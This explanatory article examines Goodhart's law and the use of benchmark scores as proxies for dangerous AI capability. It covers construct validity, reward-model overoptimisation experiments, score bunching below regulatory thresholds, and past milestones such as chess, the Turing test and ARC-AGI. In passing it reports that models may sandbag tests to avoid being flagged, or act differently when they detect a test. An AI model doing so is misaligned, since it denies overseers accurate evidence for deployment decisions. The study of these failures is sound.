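# Goodhart's law and the use of benchmark scores as signs of dangerous AI capability

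## How a test score comes to stand for danger

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop reflecting what it was meant to measure once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, half in jest, about monetary policy, and others have since applied it to areas such as exam marks and crime statistics. It matters in artificial intelligence (AI) because nobody can directly observe how dangerous a new AI system is before any harm has happened. Developers, governments and forecasters therefore rely on proxies, measurable things that stand in for what they want to know. The most common proxy is a test score. Others are the amount of computation used to train the system and publicised firsts, such as a victory over a human champion.

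### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. GSM8K, for instance, is a set of grade-school math word problems. An invented problem of the same type is "A baker fills six trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls. How many are left?" The scoring program gives a point only if the model's final answer exactly matches the stored answer, 22. A model therefore gets no point if it reasons well but slips at the last subtraction, and full credit if it guesses 22 by luck. The score is the share of problems that the model answers correctly.

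*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into a phenomenon (such as multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task that stands for it (word problems) and a metric (exact match). A benchmark has construct validity to the extent that its task and metric capture the phenomenon it is meant to measure. With 29 expert reviewers, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, most of them about ordinary abilities, so it does not show how good the tests for danger are. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks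 that were already defined. For 79%, the main or only result is a pass/fail rate, which does not measure how bad a failure would be.

### Dangerous capabilities and thresholds

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause or enable severe harm, such as guiding someone without laboratory training through making a pathogen, or finding unknown flaws in software and writing malware that exploits them. Automating AI research is a less obvious example. A system that can do its own developers' work does not harm anyone just by doing it, but it could advance all other capabilities faster than people can test and secure them.

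A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. For hacking, the threshold might be the ability to carry out a ransomware attack with no human help. For AI research, it might be the ability to replace a junior researcher at the company that built the model. A threshold for biology can even be expressed as a number. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes forecasting work that starts from a hypothetical finding that AI increases the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points.

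No responsible evaluator would run that experiment with a real pathogen, so evaluators build safer and cheaper tasks and treat the results as evidence. Murray and colleagues point out that the leading AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for capability, not risk, and that the companies measure capability itself by proxy, through benchmarks. A proxy milestone is a score or achievement that people treat as a sign that a capability, or a danger, has arrived. An example could be the first time an AI solves a hacking puzzle that took the fastest human team two hours.

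### From the score to the harm

Treating a benchmark score as a warning of danger requires five inferences: from the score to an ability under test conditions, then to an ability in real conditions, to a real advantage for some actor, to harm, and finally to a date for that harm. Each inference needs its own support. The psychologist Samuel Messick proposed in 1989 that validity lies in the evidence and assumptions that link a measurement to its interpretation and use. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) discusses this account alongside two rival ones. On Messick's view, it makes little sense to ask whether a benchmark is valid without specifying how its scores will be interpreted and used. The same score may be good evidence that one model is better than another at arithmetic but poor evidence of anything else.

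A score can misrepresent a model's ability even under test conditions. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, names two common distortions: contamination, where a benchmark's questions or answers appear in the model's training data, and errors in the answer key. The choice of questions also matters. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles large numbers. Scores can be too low as well. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, note that evaluators may fail to draw out what a model can do, because they lack a technique that others will find later or because the model deliberately underperforms.

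A model that scores well on a test may not do as well in real conditions. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used complete real-world tasks. Someone solving a hacking puzzle knows that it has a solution, whereas someone attacking a company's network doesn't know whether there is a way in and faces defenders who react. Some models can also now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release about an international expert review. An attacker who wants a model's full ability must also get past its refusals or obtain its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

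**Uplift** is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the other tools they have. A model that recites a textbook gives little uplift to somebody who owns the textbook. Most benchmark scores don't measure uplift, but Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate it in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They took five of the 40 hacking puzzles in the Cybench benchmark. The fastest human team's solving time for these ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in making malware if that puzzle were the hardest the group's AI model could solve. The baseline without a model was 25%. The estimate rose to 30–35% with the models of early 2025, and to 40–65% with a model that scores near the maximum on Cybench.

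These judgements come from very few people. Seven experts answered every question, the researchers excluded two participants who had misread the task, and the rest disagreed widely. Still, the exercise gives a numerical estimate for an inference that people usually make without noticing.

**Harm.** Malware was only one of six components in the scenario that these experts considered, an attack on a large American company. Written out, the scenario amounts to a product:

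expected yearly damage = number of groups × attempts per group × P(break-in) × P(malware works) × P(attackers reach their goal) × damage per successful attack

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If everything else stays fixed, raising the malware term from 25% to 30–35% increases expected damage by 20–40%, and raising it to 40–65% increases damage by 60–160%. But other factors will probably change too. Easier attacks may draw in more groups, and defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. If the hard step is the last one before attackers get the money, better malware changes little. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that halving a model's toxicity score need not halve the harm from offensive language.

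Developers want warning before a danger arrives, so they test for precursors, abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart note that this assumes the precursor does come first, and early enough for a test to fall between the two. But one underlying improvement could produce both abilities at once, or a new model could have both when its predecessor had neither. Any harm would also come later than the dangerous ability, because attackers first have to obtain the model, learn to use it and decide that it beats their present methods.

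Using a test score to rule out a danger requires a different link between test and danger than using it to raise an alarm. Developers often want to conclude from test results that a model is below a capability threshold. As Barnett and Thiergart explain, failure at a proxy task supports that conclusion only if nobody could do the dangerous task without being able to do the proxy. Raising an alarm requires roughly the reverse, that being able to do the proxy is enough, or nearly enough, to do the dangerous task. A written virology exam could meet neither condition, since a model might pass it and be useless to a novice in the lab, or fail it and still help that novice follow a published protocol.

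### Goodhart's law in its three wordings

All of these links can break while nobody cares about the score. Goodhart's law concerns what happens when people do care.

In the early 1970s central banks began to steer inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Of the several ways to measure money, each country tended to choose the one that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart grants that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have upset some of them anyway, but the breakdown seemed worst for the very measures that the authorities had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, Goodhart therefore proposed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

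A correlation can be real and still break down when someone uses it for control. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, imagines a government that notices that wedding ring sales predict births well, and restricts ring sales to slow population growth. Couples can marry and have children without rings, so the restriction could break the correlation without reducing births.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar claim about social statistics in the 1970s, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says he arguably made it before Goodhart. The more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, Campbell wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was a teaching experiment in Texarkana, where outside contractors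 earned money according to pupils' gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to questions that were on the final test. Campbell thought such tests could be good indicators under normal teaching, but not once the score became the goal.

Most people quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the inspection of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is catchier than Goodhart's and a good deal stronger, since it drops the words "tend to". Goodhart has described his original as a "humorous, throwaway line" with some limited observation behind it and no deeper analysis. It is safer to treat the law as a tendency. A score under pressure may lose some of its meaning or nearly all of it, depending on the case and on which of the four mechanisms in Manheim and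 Garrabrant's scheme is at work.

### Who gains from which score

Developers have reasons to want high scores on tests of general ability. Customers use the scores to compare models, investors take them as signs of progress, and developers compete on public leaderboards. Researchers also have a stake in the scores, because they rely partly on benchmarks to decide which changes count as improvements.

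On a test for danger, a developer's incentive is mostly to get a low score. Under the safety plans that Barnett and Thiergart describe, if a model succeeds at the proxy tasks, the developer withholds it or stops training until the risk has been dealt with. A high score can also bring expensive safeguards or a regulator's attention. A developer therefore benefits most from a model that scores high on programming tests and low on hacking tests, although programming and hacking draw on much the same skill.

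This can happen without fraud, because somebody has to decide which benchmarks to report, how many attempts the model gets and when to stop looking for a better way to prompt it, and that person usually works for the company. Goodhart noticed that public authorities have a similar incentive. Once they have set a target, they want to show that they have met it, and they may be lenient when they see those they regulate manipulating the result. Companies can also have the opposite incentive. A firm that sells protection against AI-driven attacks gains from an alarming hacking score, and so may a developer that wants attention for its new model.

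### Overstated, missed and misdated danger

Overstated danger is the error of concluding from a score that a model poses a danger it does not. This can happen when a model has memorised the answers to a biology test, or when it knows the material but gives attackers nothing they didn't already have. The error holds back useful technology and, after a few repetitions, leads people to ignore warnings.

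Evaluators miss a danger when they rule it out and it turns out to be real. They may have given the model poor tools, the model may have held back, or the tests may not have covered the danger. Pressure for low danger scores makes this error more likely, but companies also face pressure for high ability scores, which encourages overstatement. A single company can therefore make both errors with the same model at the same time.

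Misdated danger is a danger that a warning correctly predicts but places at the wrong time. The date can be too early, as when a forecaster takes the saturation of a hacking benchmark for the start of a crime wave that comes years later. It can also be too late, as when a model crosses a threshold some months before anyone builds a test hard enough to show it. Until the predicted harm appears, a warning that is too early looks the same as a false one.

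## Why a proxy fails when it is rewarded

Manheim and Garrabrant consider someone who wants to reach a goal but cannot observe it, and so selects on a proxy. In the simplest version, this person accepts everything that scores above a cutoff. The relationship between goal and proxy can then break down in four ways, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial, and more than one can occur at the same time. People select AI models for low scores as well as high ones. For example, a regulator might allow only models that score below a cutoff on a hacking benchmark.

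### High scores are partly luck

Regressional Goodhart can occur even when everyone is honest. Any imperfect test score contains some error, so selecting the models with the highest scores also selects models whose errors happened to be large and positive. If a lab tests 50 similar models for hacking ability and announces the highest score, that model will probably score lower on a second test.

To work out the size of the effect, let V be a model's true dangerous capability, on a scale where models average 0 and have a variance of 1. The test score is U = V + e, where e is an error with mean 0 and variance s. If V and e are normally distributed and independent, the expected capability of a model that scores u is

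E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(e)) = u / (1 + s)

Scores differ partly because capabilities differ and partly because errors do. In the formula, the fraction of a score difference expected to come from capability equals capability's share of the total variance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive a slightly more general version in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

With s = 1, a score of 3 implies an expected capability of 1.5. Suppose developers then tune their models to the test by different amounts, and outsiders don't know how much each model was tuned. If this raises s to 3, the same score implies an expected capability of only 0.75, and the chance that a model with this score has a true capability above 2 falls from 24% to 7%. Scores of 3 or more also become about four times as common, rising from 1.7% of models to 6.7%, so the test raises more alarms.

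Tuning does damage here because developers gain unequal amounts from it. If every developer gained one point, readers could subtract it, and the ranking of models would stay the same. The formula also applies to low scores. With s = 1, a score of −3 implies a capability of −1.5, so a model with a very reassuring result is probably more dangerous than it looks.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, since Bayes' rule supplies the correction. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* suggests that it is only the unavoidable error of an imperfect measure, and not what the law is about. That objection is partly right while s stays fixed, because a higher score then always implies a higher capability. But applying the correction requires knowing s, and people who reward the score can change s without noticing.

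### Heavy-tailed errors

The formula also assumes normal errors, which are extremely rarely very large. Some tests have other kinds of error. For example, a test might have no ordinary noise, but one model in a thousand has seen the answer key and gains 5 points from it. True capability is normally distributed, as before. A score of 3 is then excellent evidence of high capability, since the expected capability is 2.9. At a score of 4, the expected capability is only 0.8, and at a score of 5 it is 0.02, which is about average. Models with a true capability of 5 are so rare that a score of 5 is much more likely to come from an average model that has seen the answer key.

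A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls off more slowly than any exponential curve. A power law is the standard example. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the result of selecting on a measure depends critically on the tail of its error. These are some of the cases they worked out, all with errors that are independent of the goal:

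| Distribution of the true goal | Distribution of the error | Average goal among the selected, as the cutoff rises |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average without selection |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Keeps rising |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further selection on the measure is useless and strong when it is harmful. Their rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors is that selecting more narrowly than about the top half can be counterproductive if the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

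With independent errors, extreme selection on a heavy-tailed measure wastes the gains of moderate selection but leaves the chooser no worse off than choosing at random. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the same result under somewhat different conditions. Selection does worse than random only if the errors are largest where the goal is worst. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which the expected goal falls without limit. A milder version could occur with benchmarks if developers with weak models have the most reason to train on the test questions. The highest scores could then belong to models of below-average ability.

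*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes a benign case, in which the score and the goal stop correlating among the selected candidates but the goal keeps improving. With normally distributed goals and errors, this happens even if the two depend on each other, as long as the goal varies more than the error. So even if a hacking benchmark no longer predicts which of the five top-scoring models is the best hacker, those five may still be much better hackers than the rest.

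Whether a real test has heavy-tailed or light-tailed errors has to be measured. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer and are used by companies to train chatbots. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors, though one of the tests was ambiguous. A benchmark scored from 0 to 100% cannot have an infinite tail, but a leaked answer key can still produce an error almost as large as the whole scale.

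Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a much stronger conclusion from the tail results. They argue that nobody can write down what people want from a general-purpose AI, so nobody can measure how a training objective departs from it or find the breaking point in advance. They consider the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default under continued optimisation and want a limit on how far developers optimise such systems. They acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions. Their inference that an unknown tail is probably heavy also rests on a judgement, not derived from the theorems, about how many ways an objective can go wrong. The argument applies only partly to capability tests, because hacking ability is easier to define than human preferences and an evaluator can estimate a cheap test's errors by putting a few models through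 a more expensive and realistic one.

### Beyond the familiar range

So far the relationship between capability and score has stayed the same, and only the error has varied. In extremal Goodhart, selection moves models into a range where the old relationship doesn't hold.

A proxy can fail when a simplification that was harmless in the original range is applied outside it. Suppose that among models that solve fewer than half of a set of hacking puzzles, every extra ten points goes with one more completed step of an attack on a simulated company network. An analyst draws a straight line through these results and extends it to models that solve 95%. The line overstates the danger if the last puzzles need obscure tricks that real attackers never use, and understates it if they need the hours of patient planning that a real attack also needs. The data from weaker models fit both possibilities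 equally well.

The measuring instrument can also reach its limit. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low in winds beyond their design tolerance, which changes the relationship between measured wind and damage at those speeds. A benchmark has a similar problem once it is saturated, meaning that the best models score so near the ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them. For example, two models can both score 98% even if one is far more dangerous.

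*Embedded Agency* treats extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because it involves a sharp change in behaviour as a system scales up. Sampling more ordinary models improves the estimate of s, but may provide no information about extreme models.

### The reward-model experiment

In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI ran the classic experiment on this. To train a chatbot, a company typically collects human judgements about which of two answers is better, fits a reward model to them, and then trains the chatbot to score highly on it. The reward model is a proxy for people's preferences, and the training optimises for it very heavily.

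Human judgements cost too much for an experiment of this size, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model's answers for the proxy's score and recorded how the gold model scored the same answers. They used both best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest, and reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself.

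In both cases the gold score first went up and then came down, while the proxy score went on rising. Let d stand for how far the answers have moved from those of the original model (technically, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two). These curves fitted the gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

α is the initial benefit of optimisation and β is the rate at which overoptimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero gain at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions still held when they tested them up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gain began to shrink. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing,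 whatever their size.

Regressional Goodhart cannot explain the fall, because under the formula for normal errors the true value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy might learn from its training answers that longer answers are better, but this stops being true for the very long answers that optimisation produces.

According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), methods that train a chatbot directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, deteriorate in a similar way. Repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the deterioration, but each round helps less than the last. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much extra preference data helps, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The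 best achievable gold score grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Over the range they tested, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, that square root grows by only about 40%.

Whether a proxy fails under selection also depends on how it checks answers. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), selection by a learned verifier gave the highest true reward with about 512 candidates. With 2,048 candidates, the true reward fell to 0.10. When the verifier executed each answer, the true reward kept rising, to 0.83.

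Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a Goodhart problem in how people choose the judge whose verdicts are used as the reward. They trained AI judges of creative writing, some of which reasoned before giving a verdict while others answered at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs, but in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered at once produced the better writer, according to a larger reference judge. In one setting, the writer trained by a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 and then dropped to 501. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause, and a limited follow-up with another reference judge was inconclusive. Still, a judge's accuracy on a fixed test was a poor guide to how well it would work once a system was optimising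 against it.

These experiments optimize against a proxy much harder than developers optimize against most benchmarks. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers throughout training, whereas a developer may run a hacking benchmark only occasionally and use it to choose between a few versions. The rise and fall is therefore a warning about what can happen to benchmarks, but it doesn't let us estimate when it might happen.

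### Moving the score without the ability

A virology exam might predict how much a model could help a novice in the laboratory, because broad scientific training improves both. The correlation will hold as long as developers raise exam scores through broad training. If a developer drills its model on exam questions instead, the score rises but the model is no more helpful in the laboratory. This is causal Goodhart, in which an intervention changes the score without acting through what linked it to the goal. The intervention can also lower the score. If a developer trains a model to decline virology questions, the low exam score looks reassuring, but anyone who can get past the refusals still has access to the model's knowledge.

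A score can also become less informative even as the danger grows. Suppose every developer gives its models as much scientific training as possible. All the models become better at the exam and at laboratory help, but they no longer differ much in scientific training, which was why exam scores predicted laboratory help. The remaining differences in exam scores come from other things, such as skill with multiple-choice questions. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same point about pupils, whose results on two tests will probably correlate less after a teacher trains them in general test-taking skills.

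In adversarial Goodhart, the person who changes the score has different aims from the person who relies on it. The same act can cause both this problem and causal Goodhart. For example, a company that trains its model specifically to do well on a benchmark and then misreads its own progress has a causal problem, and if it shows the result to a regulator, the regulator has an adversarial one.

Choosing which version of a model to submit can bias its benchmark score, even if every test is run properly and every score is reported accurately. Suppose a developer has 20 versions that are all equally good at hacking, and the hacking test's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the developer submits the version with the lowest score, that score will on average be about 1.9 points below the true capability.

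Rewards can make this worse. Economists call this the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A regulator that rewards low danger scores might similarly create a market for tests that find nothing. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical model of capability testing, raises the possibility of perverse incentives for low-quality auditing. Spending on tests that are unlikely to detect a dangerous capability any sooner would be one warning sign.

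The model being tested may itself be the adversary if it sandbags, meaning that it deliberately underperforms on a test. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a model might do this to avoid being flagged as a threat or to pass a safety audit, which could distort deployment decisions and risk forecasts. Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger models.

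### Why scores gather just below a threshold

A simple example shows what a developer may do when the same skill brings in sales and triggers costly safeguards. Suppose each point on a test of computer skills brings a developer $2 million in extra sales. At 60 points the model crosses a capability threshold, and the required safeguards cost $20 million. The developer can lower the model's reported score at no cost, for instance by ending the search for better prompts early.

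If thorough testing would give the model 65 points, reporting that score earns the developer $130 million minus $20 million, or $110 million. Stopping just short of 60 earns almost $120 million, so the developer stops there. If thorough testing would give 75 points, reporting that score earns $130 million, so the developer crosses the threshold. The break-even score is 70. In general, with a threshold T, a crossing cost C and a value of b per point, every model that would score between T and T + C/b under thorough testing gets a reported score just below T.

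If 100 models have thorough scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, one per point, the published results show 11 models between 59 and 60 instead of one, and none between 60 and 70. If the safeguards cost $40 million, the gap extends to 80. More expensive safeguards therefore make a score just below the threshold less trustworthy, unless someone independent checks it.

Economists call this pattern bunching and have studied it in taxes, insurance and mortgages. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) formalizes the choice rule above, in which people whose preferred value is not too far above a cutoff choose the cutoff itself. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) documents a clear case in Colombian public contracts, whose number rises sharply within the last few percent below each legal cutoff and collapses just above it. Below the cutoff for small purchases, the excess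 is about 49,600 contracts, or 86% of the contracts within the last five percent. About 12,600 of them are exactly at the cutoff, which the law allows.

*Searching for Smurfs* (2023), a study of money laundering, explains that researchers measure such an excess by fitting a smooth curve to the values well away from the cutoff and comparing the curve with the actual count near it. Checking whether the excess moves when the cutoff does is a good test of the cause. *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (2024) examines a Chinese health insurance scheme in which patients' yearly expenses bunched at 600 yuan in 2011, when that was the ceiling for reimbursement. In 2012 the ceiling was 800 yuan, and expenses bunched there instead.

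A cluster of scores just below the threshold is good evidence that developers are responding to the threshold, but much weaker evidence about what they are hiding. In the example, 10 of the 11 models between 59 and 60 would exceed the threshold under thorough testing. Suppose every developer can also add five points through tuning that improves only the score. Developers whose models have a true level between 55 and 60 now stop just below the threshold too, since a few more points aren't worth $20 million. Those with models above 65 tune them past 70 and cross the threshold. The published scores around the threshold are unchanged, with 11 models between 59 and 60 and none from 60 to 70, but only five of the 11 now have a true level above the threshold.

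A developer may also have an innocent reason for a low score. It may have removed hacking material from the training data until the model really was below the threshold, in which case the rule has worked as intended. To tell these cases apart, an observer needs to know how many versions the developer tested, when it stopped looking for better prompts, and what score an outside tester gets from the same model.

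The pattern will be harder to see with AI models than in Colombia. Developers release far too few leading models for the number on either side of a threshold to prove much. They also can't control a score precisely. *Causal Inference under Threshold Manipulation* (2025) describes how imperfect control blurs a spike into a diffuse hump, so the absence of a clear spike doesn't prove that developers are being candid. The same incentive exists where a law sets its threshold by training computation.

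### What the theory leaves open

These arguments show that a proxy can fail under pressure, but not whether any particular benchmark has failed, or by how much. The regression formula requires a value for s, and the tail theorems require the shape of the error. People can learn these only by comparing scores with something closer to the capability itself. The model of gathering below a threshold depends on what a developer gains and loses, which outsiders rarely know.

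A proxy can also stay useful under moderate optimisation pressure. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, optimisation improved the true score at first, and stopping at the peak would have kept the gain. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a similar result, which it calls "Goldilocks' law". However little information a proxy can carry about the true goal, some proxy improves on the present state of affairs if the system optimising it is weak enough. The theorem gives no way to tell whether a particular proxy is one that does. Actual benchmarks may be more reliable than the worst cases suggest, and there is some evidence that the ranking of models survives years of heavy benchmark use.

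A benchmark score that has lost its meaning under Goodhart's law supports a low estimate of a model's ability no better than a high one. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) read too much into the law in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, where they hold that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible and use the law to dismiss rising scores as evidence against that claim. Benchmark flaws can also make models look weaker than they are. For example, Landgrebe and Smith cite programming tests that reject correct solutions.

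## What past AI milestones did and did not signal

People have proposed proxy milestones for AI since 1950. Machines have now reached several of them, so we can compare what people expected each one to show with how a machine reached it and what followed. Most of the proposers were thinking about intelligence, not danger. Their milestones still matter here because many forecasts of severe harm assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, and people have treated each of these achievements as a sign that AGI was near.

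### Chess

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. Strong human players recognise kinds of position that call for certain kinds of strategy, and Hofstadter accepted an argument that programs without this ability could never match them. Panellists at a 1984 computing conference were still divided over whether any machine would one day beat the world's best player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

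IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, using specialised hardware to look ahead through enormous numbers of possible moves. The computer scientist Ernest Davis had described its limits before that match, when Kasparov could still win. Davis noted in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Deep Blue could only produce an extremely good next move. It could not explain what checkmate was, or work out whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

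Hofstadter had therefore been wrong about what the milestone required. A system could beat Kasparov and still be far from general intelligence, and anyone who took the victory as a sign of AGI would have been decades early at best. Yet Hofstadter later gave the victory more weight. In a 2023 interview, excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he listed Deep Blue first among the "unreachable goals" that AI had begun to reach, ahead of Go, translation and poetry. This series of successes persuaded him that AI might soon eclipse humans, though he could not say whether "soon" meant five years or 20.

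### The Turing test

In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is which. Turing's criterion was whether judges would go wrong as often as they do when a man pretends to be a woman. *Who are you?* (2026) explains that he made a separate prediction for around the year 2000, that the average judge would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. People often misquote this prediction as the test's pass mark.

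Programs fooled judges long before they could hold a conversation. PARRY imitated a paranoid patient, and psychiatrists who read transcripts did no better than chance at telling it from real patients. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, explains this by the choice of role, since real paranoid patients also give unresponsive answers. Joseph Weintraub's program won the first Loebner Prize contest, held in Boston in 1991, through a similar choice. The rules restricted each conversation to a topic and forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile". Weintraub chose "whimsical conversation", so the program's nonsense looked like whimsy, and five of the ten judges rated it human. Shieber, a referee at the contest, asked Weintraub how a judge could have unmasked the program, and both methods he suggested would have broken the rules. Three judges also mistook a woman who knew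 a great deal about Shakespeare for a computer.

Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen at the University of California San Diego ran a much more careful experiment, released the results in 2025 and published them in a journal in 2026. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes the design. Nearly 500 people took part, some of them students and the rest recruited online. Each interrogator chatted with a human and a language model at the same time for five minutes (15 in a replication), then judged which one was human. A model that nobody could tell from a person would be chosen 50% of the time. When the models were prompted to adopt a particular human character, interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Without that prompt, the figures fell to 36% and 38%.

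The comparison systems are the best evidence of what the test measures. ELIZA, a 1960s program that responds to keywords using fixed rules, won 23% of its games, and GPT-4o won 21%. GPT-4o could write working software and answer questions on almost any subject, so it should have scored far above ELIZA on a test of general intelligence. Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, and notes that the successful models won partly by making the kinds of mistakes people make.

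The researchers also suspected that models cannot work out for themselves how to seem human. A Finnish experiment from May 2026 casts some doubt on this. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own prompt and added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. They expected the model to fail, because Finnish is rare in training data and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the model and three were undecided. Judges who relied on slang and casual grammar were wrong more often than right. The overall result was 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect identification. However, the sample was small and the 95% confidence interval ran from roughly −0.3 to 0.4, so the judges may have had a modest ability to spot the model.

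The Turing test was therefore a poor sign of general intelligence, but it turned out to be reasonable evidence of a narrower danger that it was not proposed to detect. A program that strangers mistake for a person could be useful for fraud or political manipulation, and Jones describes the test as "a game about lying". This evidence is incomplete, because the experiment did not measure whether anyone handed over money or changed a vote, or whether a swindler does better with a chatbot than without one.

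### ARC-AGI

Deep Blue showed that a system can excel at one task and be incapable of anything else. The AI researcher François Chollet designed ARC-AGI to avoid this problem. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet had argued in 2019 that developers with unlimited training data can "buy" any level of skill at a task (quoted in Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*). He gave the puzzles unfamiliar rules to make that harder.

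The top score on ARC-AGI rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* called this a "genuine breakthrough" in adapting to new tasks and said that brute force alone did not explain it.

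OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, as Chollet acknowledged in a statement reposted by Willison (2024). The scored puzzles came from a separate set, so this training did not give o3 the answers. But some of the jump may have come from practice with the format, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell how much.

The system also cost far more than a person. A high price limits who can use an ability, but only while the price stays high. Notes from the Circus puts the high-scoring run at $456,000, or $4,560 a puzzle, against about $5 for a human. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, reports that the cheaper setting cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. Three months later, Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* reported a revised estimate of about $200 a puzzle for that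 setting. Multiplied by 172, that estimate would put the expensive setting at about $34,000 a puzzle.

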